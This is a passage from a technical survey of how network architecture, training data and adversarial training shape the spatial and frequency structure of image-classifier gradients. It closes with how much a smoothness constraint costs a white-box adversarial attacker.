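Even-numbered pixels lie in two windows and odd-numbered pixels in one, so a constant incoming signal can become a gradient that repeats every two pixels. If every incoming signal equals 1, the filter [1, 1, 1] gives the gradient 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, and [1, −2, 1] gives 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on.

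*Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs* (Kinoshita and Kiya, 2020) describes the backward step as inserting zeros between the incoming signals and then convolving the result with the filter. Inserting the zeros copies the signal's low-frequency power to high frequencies, and the filter has to remove the copy. It can remove the copy completely only if it is the convolution of a block of equal weights, as wide as the stride, with some other filter. In one dimension with a stride of 2, the weights in even positions must have the same sum as the weights in odd positions. The filter [1, 2, 1] meets this condition, so it turns a constant signal of 1 into a constant gradient of 2.

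Because training is unlikely to satisfy the condition exactly, Kinoshita and Kiya placed a fixed averaging layer before each strided convolution. In a small network, this removed the checkerboard from the gradient produced by a steady signal. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images also rose in all four networks they trained, for example from 81.2% to 86.2% in the 18-layer ResNet. However, their condition concerns steady signals, and with uncorrelated signals, [1, 2, 1] at a stride of 2 still gives odd-numbered pixels twice the variance of even-numbered ones.

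The covariance function C(r) averages over positions, so it does not show this unevenness. With [1, 2, 1] and uncorrelated signals, the average variance is 3 and the average covariance between neighbours is 2, so the correlation is 0.67, the same as without the stride. Detecting the grid requires separate statistics for even and odd pixels, or the full covariance matrix.

In the extreme case, a filter one pixel wide with a stride of 2 reads only one position in four, so only that quarter receives gradient through it. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, point out that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such layers. The other positions still receive gradient through a parallel path with wider filters. In the usual version of ResNet-50, the first one-pixel layer with a stride of 2 comes after the network has halved the image's resolution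 twice, so its grid repeats every eight image pixels. Herdt and colleagues used gradient descent to reconstruct photographs from the hidden layers of an untrained ResNet-34. The reconstructions were noisy, and since the network was untrained, the noise cannot come from training. A version that downsampled by bilinear interpolation (a weighted average of nearby values) did not produce noisy reconstructions.

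In a later paper, *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), the group gives a two-dimensional example. They apply a 2 × 2 filter with a stride of 2 to a 16 × 16 image. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, so the gradient of the summed outputs is −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else.

Herdt and colleagues tried several remedies on trained networks. One changes only the backward pass, replacing the gradient at each strided convolution with the mean of four copies shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction. This is the same 2 × 2 averaging that Kinoshita and Kiya build into the network. Another replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and bilinear downsampling between them, trained to reproduce the original layer's output. The replacement network lost little accuracy on ImageNet (76.05% against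 76.15% for ResNet-50), and its gradient maps had a lower total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. They divided each map by its mean absolute value before measuring total variation, so that a weaker gradient alone would not lower the result.

Herdt and colleagues mapped gradients at hidden layers and left the first strided convolution unchanged, so the total variation of their maps does not measure smoothness at the pixels. They also tested the maps by deleting the most important values first and recording the model's confidence, which should fall quickly if the map is right. Maps from the replacement network did worse, with deletion scores 11.8% higher on average. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolutions make the original model depend on some positions more than others. If so, the grid is part of the model's sensitivity, and an attacker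 who smooths it away loses some of the first-order gain.

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window, so the backward pass sends the whole signal to the position that held the maximum and nothing to the others. Average-pooling divides the signal equally among the positions. With non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows and an incoming signal of 1 everywhere, average-pooling gives a constant gradient of ¼, while max-pooling gives a single 1 and three zeros in each window. If the maximum is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, then after subtracting the mean, the max-pooling gradients at any two positions in the same window have a correlation of −⅓. The image determines where the maximum lies, so the pattern changes from image to image, unlike the fixed grid of a strided convolution.

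### Gradient spectra layer by layer

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, followed the gradient back through ResNet-50 and measured its spectrum at each layer. They averaged the Fourier amplitude over all directions and fitted a straight line to amplitude against frequency. The closer this line's negative slope is to zero, the more high-frequency content the gradient has. In the block of layers nearest the output, they saw no strong high-frequency pattern. Moving back towards the input, the slope jumped towards zero at each downsampling step and stayed roughly constant through the other layers of each block. They compared layers only within a block, because feature maps of different sizes have spectra of different lengths.

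An untrained ResNet-50 produced almost the same curve. This agrees with the filter calculation, since independent random weights leave the shape of the spectrum unchanged on average. Whatever downsampling adds therefore persists to the next layer. When Muzellec and colleagues switched to average-pooling, the high-frequency content dropped markedly. They attribute the difference to max-pooling, but in ResNet-50 they also replaced the strided convolutions, so this comparison cannot separate the two causes.

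VGG16, an older network whose convolutions all have a stride of 1, gives a cleaner comparison. Max-pooling raised the high-frequency power of VGG16's gradient above the level after convolutions, while average-pooling reduced it below that level. Within each block of the trained network, the convolutions made the gradient smoother, as filters with mostly positive autocorrelation would. Pooling with a stride of 1, which avoids downsampling, added less high-frequency power than pooling with a stride of 2, but a stride of 4 added no more than a stride of 2.

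Traces of such grids also appear in finished attacks. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) added different random noise to 1,000 copies of an image, attacked each copy on ResNet-50 and summed the perturbations. Faint checkerboard patterns emerged, and stronger noise made them clearer and changed their period. Summing cancels the parts that vary between copies, leaving those tied to fixed positions, as a strided layer's grid would be. Menn and colleagues suggest that the patterns may be related to checkerboard artefacts seen in other neural networks, but they did not test this. The patterns were faint even after summing 1,000 perturbations, which implies that the fixed grid makes up only a small part of a single perturbation.

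*From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (2020) reports periodic patterns in attacks on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. Different attacks on the same network produced similar patterns, which suggests that the architecture causes them. Segmentation networks often enlarge their feature maps after shrinking them, and the paper lists this enlargement as another possible cause.

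Muzellec and colleagues also tested how much the gradient's high frequencies matter by removing them and using the rest to predict how the model's output would respond to a small change in the image. The prediction error stayed close to that of the full gradient, even when only very low frequencies were left. Setting the gradient to zero or shuffling its values caused larger errors, about ten times as large in a vision transformer and in ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. They concluded that the high-frequency content is uninformative and can count as noise.

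That conclusion applies to attacks only under a further assumption. If h is the part of the gradient that the filter removes and v is the change to the image, the prediction from the filtered gradient is off by h·v. As with coin-toss noise and the sign attack, this product is typically about √d times smaller when v points in a random direction than when it points along h. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388. The removed frequencies may therefore have little effect on the prediction for typical changes but still help an attacker considerably.

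### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into separate square patches. In ViT-B/16, a common version, each patch is 16 pixels wide and contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. The network multiplies the values x_P of each patch P by the same matrix E, which turns them into a vector called a token, and later layers exchange information between tokens. If s_P is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token of patch P, then the gradient at the patch's pixels is

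g_P = Eᵀs_P.

If the entries of s_P are uncorrelated and have variance σ², the covariance matrix of the gradient within a patch is σ²EᵀE. The correlation between the gradients at two pixels is then the cosine similarity between their columns in E, so pixels with similar columns have similar gradients. ViT-B/16 turns 768 pixel values into a token with 768 entries, so the columns of E could in principle be orthogonal, which would make the gradient uncorrelated within the patch.

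The correlation also depends on the pixels' positions in the patch. For example, if a patch has four pixels and the matrix E has rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), two token signals u and v produce the gradient (u + v, u + v, u − v, u − v). When u and v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation is 1 between pixels 1 and 2, 0 between pixels 2 and 3, and 1 between pixels 3 and 4.

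Neighbouring pixels on either side of a patch border belong to different tokens. If the tokens' signals are uncorrelated, so are the gradients at the two pixels. If the signals are identical, every patch has the same gradient, so the correlation across the border equals the correlation between opposite ends of a single patch, which is usually weaker than between neighbours. For the gradient to continue smoothly across the border, the signals of adjacent tokens have to differ in a way that gives the pixels on either side similar gradients.

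A covariance function would barely show such breaks between wide patches. If patches are 16 pixels wide, only one in 16 pairs of horizontally adjacent pixels straddles a border, so even a complete loss of correlation there lowers the average by about 6%, though at a distance of eight pixels, half of the pairs straddle a border.

So far the evidence for breaks is visual. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes fine texture in the gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that first exchanges information within local windows. The texture lines up with those windows, but the paper only observes this and doesn't measure it. It also warns about the blocks in maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining classifications. Grad-CAM computes a 7 × 7 map for these networks and enlarges it 32 times, so its blocks are not evidence about the gradient at the pixels.

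Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, computed how changes to the pixels of a training image would affect its measured influence on a prediction. They compared maps from ViT-B/16 with maps from two ResNets, and the ViT-B/16 maps consistently showed a patch structure. They say this is because the gradient is computed independently in each patch, which limits the map's resolution to the patch size. However, only the final multiplication by Eᵀ is independent in each patch, because s_P depends on the whole image. The architecture doesn't impose the resolution limit either, since E can give every pixel in a patch a different gradient.

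Older work shows similar patterns in actual perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) trained three small networks to tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one. Perturbations against the transformer were square patches, while those against the convolutional network were stripes repeated across the image. The paper also computed universal perturbations, each designed to work on many images, for networks trained on photographs. These showed a tile pattern for vision transformers and for MLP-Mixer, which also cuts the image into patches. The Mixer perturbations looked less smooth locally than those for transformers or convolutional networks. Cutting an image into patches can therefore leave a grid in the perturbation without making the pattern inside each patch smooth.

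A direct test would check whether the gradient is less correlated between pixels 16 and 17 of a row, which a patch border separates, than between pixels 15 and 16, which share a patch. Repeating the test on an untrained transformer would show how much of any drop in correlation comes from the architecture alone.

Power spectra do not settle whether transformers have smoother gradients than convolutional networks. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) found that DeepFool perturbations against a vision transformer spread over almost the entire spectrum, more widely than those against ResNet-50. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) found high-frequency distortion for ResNet-50 and mostly low-frequency distortion for the other models it tested. The second paper's attack altered the phases of an image's Fourier components, so the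 difference in attacks may explain the conflicting results.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* reports that low and middle frequencies harm transformers on three datasets and with four attacks, in both ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. Swin-B normally uses patches only four pixels wide, so patch width is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

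## How training data and learning shape the gradient

In a linear classifier, which is simple enough to test exactly, highly correlated pixels can receive opposite gradients. This contradicts a common explanation for why gradients are smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so they carry nearly the same information, and the explanation holds that a classifier should therefore respond to them in nearly the same way. Ilyas and colleagues reasoned along these lines when they averaged the gradient over tiles.

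### Two correlated pixels

Suppose that images from two equally common classes have normally distributed pixels, with the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes, and that Δμ is the difference between the class means. The classifier with the lowest error rate compares the score w·x with a threshold, where

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

The derivative of the score with respect to pixel i is wᵢ. The gradient of the loss is w multiplied by a number that is the same for every pixel, so the gradient has the same spatial pattern as the weights.

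Take two neighbouring pixels with variance 1, correlation 0.9 and Δμ = (1, 0.8). Inverting Σ gives

w = (1 − 0.9 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.9 × 1) / 0.19 ≈ (1.47, −0.53).

Both pixels are brighter on average in the second class, yet brightness at the second pixel lowers the classifier's score for that class. The two pixels share most of their random variation, so subtracting some of the second from the first cancels much of that variation and makes the class difference easier to detect. This reduces the error rate only slightly, from 32.0% with the smooth weights w = Δμ to 30.4% with the best weights.

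The sign of the second weight depends on the class differences as well as the correlation between the pixels. The weight is negative here because the class difference at the second pixel is 0.8 times that at the first, which is less than the correlation of 0.9. If Δμ were (1, 0.9), the second weight would be zero, and if it were (1, 1), both weights would be 0.53.

The same calculation can be done in terms of frequency by replacing the two pixels with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The sum is the slowly varying part, with variance 1.9, and the difference is the fine detail, with variance 0.1. Δμ has a component of 1.27 along the sum and 0.14 along the difference, so fine detail makes up 1.2% of the energy of Δμ. Dividing each component by its variance gives 0.67 and 1.41, so fine detail makes up 82% of the energy of w.

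For larger images with stationary statistics, ignoring the borders, the rule becomes

w(f) = Δμ(f) / S(f),

where w(f) and Δμ(f) are the amplitudes at frequency f and S(f) is the power spectrum of the images within a class. If S(f) falls with the square of frequency, it is 10,000 times smaller at 100 cycles per image than at 1. A class difference at the higher frequency then needs only a ten-thousandth of the amplitude to receive the same weight. The weights lean towards fine detail unless Δμ(f) falls at least as fast as S(f). If the two fall at the same rate, w has a flat spectrum, like the nearly even one that Yin and colleagues measured for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.

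Training on too few images makes the weights rougher still. Estimating Δμ from n images of each class adds an error with variance 2S(f)/n, even if Σ is known exactly. Dividing by S(f) gives the weights an error with variance 2/(nS(f)). In photographs, this variance grows with the square of frequency. The weights then contain fine-grained noise even at frequencies where the classes do not differ.

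### Regularisation and short training

Classifiers rarely reach the weights Σ⁻¹Δμ. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, changes the solution to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. This adds λ to every variance before the division, which has little effect where the variance is large and a large effect where it is small. In the two-pixel example, λ = 1 gives weights of about (0.40, 0.22), and any λ above 0.125 makes both weights positive.

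Stopping training early has a similar effect. Suppose gradient descent starts from w = 0 and minimizes ½w·Σw − w·Δμ, whose minimum is at Σ⁻¹Δμ. With a step size of 0.1, a component with variance s covers 1 − (1 − 0.1s)ᵗ of the distance to its final value in t steps. After ten steps, the sum of the two weights has covered 88% of its distance and their difference only 10%, so the weights are about (0.51, 0.32). The second weight first turns negative at step 64.

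In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) found the same order in a deep network, a ResNet-18 that they attacked at intervals while it trained on CIFAR-10. Early perturbations were large and mostly low in frequency, and later ones were smaller and higher in frequency. They relate this to the tendency of deep networks to learn low-frequency features first. Judging from the linear calculation, one cause may be that gradient descent learns fine detail last because it varies least in photographs.

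### Linear networks with full-width filters

Architecture also affects which weights training finds, even when it does not limit which weights are possible. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied networks without activation functions. At any depth, such a network computes w·x for some w, and its gradient with respect to x is w. They compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones whose filters span the whole row of pixels and wrap around at the ends. Both kinds can produce every possible w, so any systematic difference after training comes from how each kind builds w from its layers' weights.

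When a linear classifier can separate the training classes and training uses the exponential loss exp(−y w·x), with labels y of 1 and −1, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. The direction of w therefore converges during training, but its length does not. In fully connected networks of any depth, w converges in direction to the vector with the smallest ℓ2 norm that satisfies y w·x ≥ 1 on every training image. In a network with one convolutional layer and a final layer, w converges in direction to the vector with the smallest sum of Fourier magnitudes |w(f)| under the same condition.

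The second result follows because convolution multiplies each frequency separately. If a(f) is the Fourier transform of the filter and b(f) that of the final layer's weights, then w(f) = a(f)b(f), up to a constant factor. In this setting gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights, which equals the sum of |a(f)|² + |b(f)|² over all frequencies. For a given product w(f), |a(f)|² + |b(f)|² is at least 2|w(f)|, with equality when the two magnitudes are equal. Keeping the squared weights small therefore keeps the sum of |w(f)| small.

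Such a sum is lower when a few frequencies hold all the energy. Fourier magnitudes of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have the same energy, but their sums are 1 and 1.4. With L layers, the sum is over |w(f)|^(2/L). Four layers therefore give 1 and 1.67, and the advantage of concentration grows with depth. A survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), describes this result alongside a parallel one for networks whose layers multiply each pixel by its own weight. In those networks the sum is over pixels instead of frequencies, and training leads to weights concentrated in a few pixels.

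Gunasekar and colleagues assumed without proof that the loss reaches zero and that the direction of w converges. For networks with more than two layers, they showed only that training ends at a stationary point of the penalized problem, which may not be its best solution.

The penalty applies equally to low and high frequencies. A w with a single frequency is a wave across the whole image, so its values are correlated even between distant pixels. The theorem therefore predicts strong, long-range correlation but not smoothness.

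### Narrow filters and the uncertainty principle

Practical networks use filters a few pixels wide. Gunasekar and colleagues warned that narrower filters could change the bias, and Caro and colleagues argue that such filters push the bias towards high frequencies. They base this on the Fourier uncertainty principle, which implies that a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. For example, on a row of 32 pixels, a three-pixel filter can have zero response at two of the 32 frequencies at most, while a full-width filter can respond to a single frequency.

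A filter that is narrow in space must spread over a range of frequencies, but those frequencies can be mostly low. The filter [1, 2, 1] has 92% of its power in the lower half of the spectrum, while the equally narrow [1, −2, 1] has 92% in the upper half. Caro and colleagues nevertheless state as a theorem that concentrating each filter in space raises the share of high-frequency energy in w. Their proof uses an inequality under which a filter's energy outside a small window and its energy outside a low-frequency band cannot both be small. This sets a minimum high-frequency share for a narrow filter, but a wide filter may already exceed that minimum. For example, replacing a full-width alternating wave with [1, 2, 1] makes the filter narrower but lowers its frequency.

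Caro and colleagues extend their argument from one filter to a whole network by bounding the low-frequency share of several convolutions by the product of the individual filters' shares, but this bound can fail. On a row of four pixels that wraps around, [1, 2, 1] has two thirds of its energy at frequency zero, so the bound for two such layers is 44%, but the actual share is 89%. The bound holds for the energies themselves, but it can fail when they are divided by the total energy to get shares. The proof also leaves out the final layer, which can have any spectrum.

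Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, derived the penalties for two layers exactly. With filters one pixel wide, the narrowest possible, the penalty is proportional to the ordinary ℓ2 norm of w and has no frequency preference. With filters two pixels wide, it is proportional to the square root of the smallest value, over all α between −1 and 1, of the sum of

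|w(f)|² / (1 + α cos 2πf)

over frequencies f in cycles per pixel. A positive α makes low frequencies cheaper and a negative α makes high ones cheaper, and the penalty uses whichever suits w. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite an earlier result that training on a single image gives a low-pass or a high-pass solution depending on that image.

This point holds for every filter width because of a symmetry. Reversing the sign of every second weight in each filter and in the final layer swaps low and high frequencies in w, but leaves the filter widths and the sum of squared weights unchanged. If the training images undergo the same reversal, gradient descent proceeds exactly as before. In a linear convolutional network, any preference that narrow filters have for high frequencies must therefore depend on the data.

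### Four architectures on CIFAR-10

The case for a high-frequency bias thus rests mainly on experiments. Caro and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: fully connected, full-width convolutional, bounded-width convolutional (with small filters), and locally connected (with equally small windows but separate weights at each position). They trained each kind with one or three hidden layers, and with or without ReLUs. They attacked each network with PGD under three norms and with two other attacks, and compared the spectra of the perturbations and of the gradients.

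The full-width networks behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In linear networks with one hidden layer, the Fourier magnitudes of w summed to 1,598 for full-width convolutional networks and 2,232 for fully connected ones, although the ℓ2 norms were nearly equal. With three hidden layers, the full-width sum fell to 1,418. The perturbations of the full-width networks were also concentrated in fewer frequencies.

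Bounded-width networks had more high-frequency energy in their perturbations, especially with three hidden layers. This energy was not concentrated in a few frequencies, since the Fourier magnitudes summed to 2,623, more than for fully connected networks. Locally connected networks had less high-frequency energy than bounded-width ones. The uncertainty principle alone cannot explain this difference, because both use equally narrow windows. Caro and colleagues conclude that the bias also requires the same filter at every position.

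They then tested which frequencies each network could learn to use. For every class, they drew a fixed random pattern within a ring of low, medium or high frequencies, and added it to every training and test image of that class. A network that learns the patterns can classify an image from its pattern alone. They scaled the patterns to a similar strength relative to the images in each ring. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of linear networks with three hidden layers.

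| Network | No signal | Low frequency | Medium frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41 | 100.0 | 46.37 | 41.21 |
| Full-width convolution | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.80 | 40.97 |
| Bounded-width convolution | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.17 | 98.47 |
| Locally connected | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.36 | 54.73 |

These networks can all represent the same linear classifiers, so the gap between 98.47% and 40.97% comes from learning. Depth also mattered, since a bounded-width network with one hidden layer reached only 53.60% on the high-frequency signal. However, the test does not distinguish what a network would eventually learn from what it learns quickly. Caro and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each architecture, and the rate they list for full-width networks is a fifth of the rate for fully connected ones, so slow learning may account for part of the gap.

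In a related test, they scattered the signal over random frequencies. When they cut the share of frequencies carrying the signal from 20% to 10%, the accuracy of the linear full-width network rose from 70.3% to 79.6%, as expected if it is biased toward using few frequencies. The fully connected network's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 45.3%. The bounded-width network was the most accurate in both cases, but its accuracy also fell, from 97.3% to 92.3%. It therefore seems to succeed because it can pick up weak signals at many frequencies rather than because it is biased toward few.

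On MNIST, the spectrum did not differ between architectures. Caro and colleagues attribute this to the digits' lack of useful high-frequency information. The result is consistent with the symmetry of linear networks, which makes the bias depend on the information in the data.

*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, covers five datasets. Bounded-width networks had higher-frequency gradients and perturbations than full-width ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, but the results differed on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. The abstract's claim that the effect is independent of the training dataset is therefore too broad. On grey-scale CIFAR-10, the high-frequency share of w fell steadily as the filters widened from 3 to 32 pixels, and the trend was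 stronger in deeper networks.

Caro and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which have almost no convolutions. Transformers with patches 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide had lower-frequency perturbations than a ResNet-18 whose training they had stopped at a similar accuracy of about 80%. Larger patches lowered the frequencies, as did giving each patch its own weights instead of one shared matrix. At a budget of 8 grey levels out of 255, PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of images against every transformer and on every image against the ResNet-18, so this budget is too large to show which network is more robust.

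In the 2024 version's comparison of pretrained ImageNet models, purely convolutional networks again had the highest frequencies, and hybrids of convolution and transformer fell between them and pure transformers. These models differ in many ways besides their filters, including their downsampling, which adds high frequencies to the gradient even before training.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the gradient because it penalizes the first-order gain. Against a linear classifier, an ℓ2 attack with budget ε moves the score by ε‖w‖₂ toward the wrong class, so large weights make the attack stronger even when they improve accuracy on clean images. For the two normally distributed classes above, the weights with the lowest error rate under attack are proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, the same formula as for weight decay, where λ grows with ε. In the two-pixel example, the second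 weight turns positive once ε exceeds 0.056, about 4% of the distance between the class means.

An ℓ∞ attack instead moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, and the best second weight is exactly zero for every ε between about 0.026 and 0.5. After training against either attack, the two pixels' weights no longer oppose each other, but ℓ2 training makes them more alike while ℓ∞ training makes them sparse.

The formula for ℓ2 attacks may also explain the result with "flipped" images in *Hold me tight!*, where adversarial training kept the perturbations at high frequencies. Adding λ mostly suppresses components with little variance, which are the high frequencies in ordinary photographs but the low frequencies in the flipped images.

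Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarially trained models have gradients aligned with features that people find meaningful. Several groups have since confirmed this alignment, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) recount in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. A gradient can align with an object without being smooth, since a gradient that follows the object's outline changes abruptly across that outline.

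Recent measurements support the prediction of sparsity. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained convolutional networks. ℓ∞ adversarial training raised the Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.74 on clothing images, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The small increase on ImageNet may reflect weak training. Training there allowed each pixel to change by only about one grey level, compared with 25 on the other two datasets, and the network classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly.

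The Gini index does not depend on where pixels are, so it can rise whether the gradient becomes smoother or rougher. The evidence for greater smoothness comes from spectra that Yin, Maiya and their colleagues measured, which show that adversarial training shifted CIFAR-10 perturbations and gradients towards low frequencies.

Bhusal and colleagues also placed a Gaussian blur after the first block of layers during adversarial training. Sparsity on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 0.67, but the gradient maps became more consistent when the image contained random noise. Of 65 graduate students, 58% chose the maps from the blurred network as the easiest to understand, compared with 27% for plain adversarial training and 15% for ordinary training. This suggests that a network's gradient can look more coherent to people without becoming less sparse.

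### Features in superposition

Learned representations also constrain how an attack combines its effects. Stevinson and colleagues start from the idea of superposition, that networks encode more features than they have dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. With more features than dimensions, these directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature changes the measured values of others.

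In their simplest setting, a linear network compresses the input x to a shorter vector h = Wx and scores class c as v_c·h. The perturbation that most increases the score of class t over that of class s under an ℓ2 budget is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(v_t − v_s).

The ℓ2 rule also applies when the gradient is written as a product of two layers. If four inputs each give evidence for a different class, a network could store them in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The best perturbation for turning class 1 into class 2 is then proportional to (−1, 1, 1, −1). It also raises the evidence for class 3 and lowers the evidence for class 4, because input 3 shares an axis with input 1, and input 4 with input 2. If the network had four dimensions and stored the inputs without overlap, the best perturbation would be proportional to (−1, 1, 0, 0).

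PGD perturbations against such networks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction this formula gives. This agreement is expected in a linear network, where that direction is the steepest, so it provides little evidence about superposition. A stronger test removed the compression by giving the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes. In that test, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack that left the true class unchanged.

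The training data determined how the features were arranged. Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together and trained networks from different random starting points. With independent inputs, the arrangements differed between networks, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one to another. When inputs were active together in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

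For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final layer of a vision transformer. They used the final layer's weights to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The account therefore explains much of the attack in heavily compressed networks and little of it in other networks. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

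These correlations are between features and classes rather than neighbouring pixels. In a deep network, W becomes the derivative of the internal activations with respect to the pixels, and each of its rows is a pattern across the image. The arrangement of features determines how much of each pattern enters the perturbation, while the earlier layers determine whether the patterns are smooth. Even smooth patterns can combine into a rougher one. For example, subtracting [1, 2, 1, 0] from [0, 1, 2, 1] gives [−1, −1, 1, 1], which changes sign between the two middle pixels, where both patterns are positive.

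## What a smooth perturbation costs an attacker who knows the model

An attacker who can compute the gradient can already take the best small step within the perturbation budget. Requiring the perturbation to be smooth only removes options, and how much this weakens the attack depends on how smooth the gradient already is.

### The gain left after tiling

Suppose that δ must have a single value within each square tile of n pixels. Let P stand for tile averaging, so that Pg is the tile-averaged gradient. Deviations from the tile mean cancel when δ is constant across the tile, so g·δ = Pg·δ. Under an ℓ2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a best gain of ε‖Pg‖₂, compared with ε‖g‖₂ without the rule. The share of the gain that remains is

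‖Pg‖₂ / ‖g‖₂,

which is the cosine similarity between g and Pg that Ilyas and colleagues measured on ImageNet. Their results therefore also show what tiling costs an ℓ2 attacker, to first order.

For the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) and tiles of two pixels, Pg is (1, 1, 1.5, 1.5). With an ℓ2 budget of 2, the best gain falls from 10 to 5.1.

A simple model shows how the cost depends on correlation. Assume that all gradient values have mean zero and the same variance, and that every pair of pixels in a tile has the same correlation ρ. The variance of a tile's mean is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single pixel, so the share of the gain that remains is about

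√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

| Pixels per tile | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

With 16 pixels per tile and a correlation of only 0.2, the attacker keeps half the gain and could recover the rest by doubling the budget. In real gradients the correlation falls with distance, so ρ is the average over all pairs of pixels in the tile, which is lower for wider tiles.

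How much gain the attacker loses also depends on the norm. Take a single tile of four pixels with the gradient (4, 0, 0, 0). An ℓ1 attacker would put the whole budget into the first pixel, so spreading it evenly over all four leaves a quarter of the gain. An ℓ2 attacker keeps half. An ℓ∞ attacker loses nothing, because changing the other three pixels uses up no budget.

The smooth perturbations within a budget are a subset of all the perturbations within it, so a smoothness restriction cannot raise the best first-order gain or the highest attainable loss, even if the loss is far from linear. If a smooth attack does better in an experiment, either the unrestricted attack missed a better perturbation or the two attacks had different budgets.

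### Averaging and the sign step

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best tile-constant perturbation is ε·sign(Pg), with gain ε‖Pg‖₁. In the four-pixel example with ε = 1, the gain falls from 9 to 5. If the gradient values are jointly normal, the expected share of the gain is the same as in the table above.

The attacker has to average the gradient over each tile before taking signs. In a tile with gradient (4, −2), averaging first gives (1, 1), whose signs are both positive, so the gain is 2ε. If the attacker takes signs first, they average to zero and the tile is unchanged.

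A short formula gives the amount by which taking signs weakens correlations. Two jointly normal values with mean zero and correlation ρ behave like the projections of a random vector onto two directions separated by an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The projections have opposite signs with probability θ/π. The correlation between the signs is therefore

1 − 2θ/π = (2/π)·arcsin ρ.

At ρ = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so the signs differ a third of the time, which gives the correlation of 0.33 mentioned earlier. For ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, the sign correlations are 0.13 and 0.71.

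### Why attacks tolerate the loss

Losing half the first-order gain doesn't necessarily halve the success rate. In one test of how accurate a gradient has to be, Ilyas and colleagues ran a single FGSM step at ε = 0.05, using the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the pixels and random signs for the rest. The model then misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 random ImageNet images, though it may have already misclassified some of them before the step.

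Half of the randomly chosen signs are correct by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct. The random signs add nothing to the gain on average, which leaves an expected first-order gain of 20% of the maximum. In the simple model, tiles of 16 pixels keep 25% of the maximum gain even if neighbouring gradient values are uncorrelated, with the correct sign at 58% of pixels. Tiling would therefore keep more gain than these mostly random steps did.

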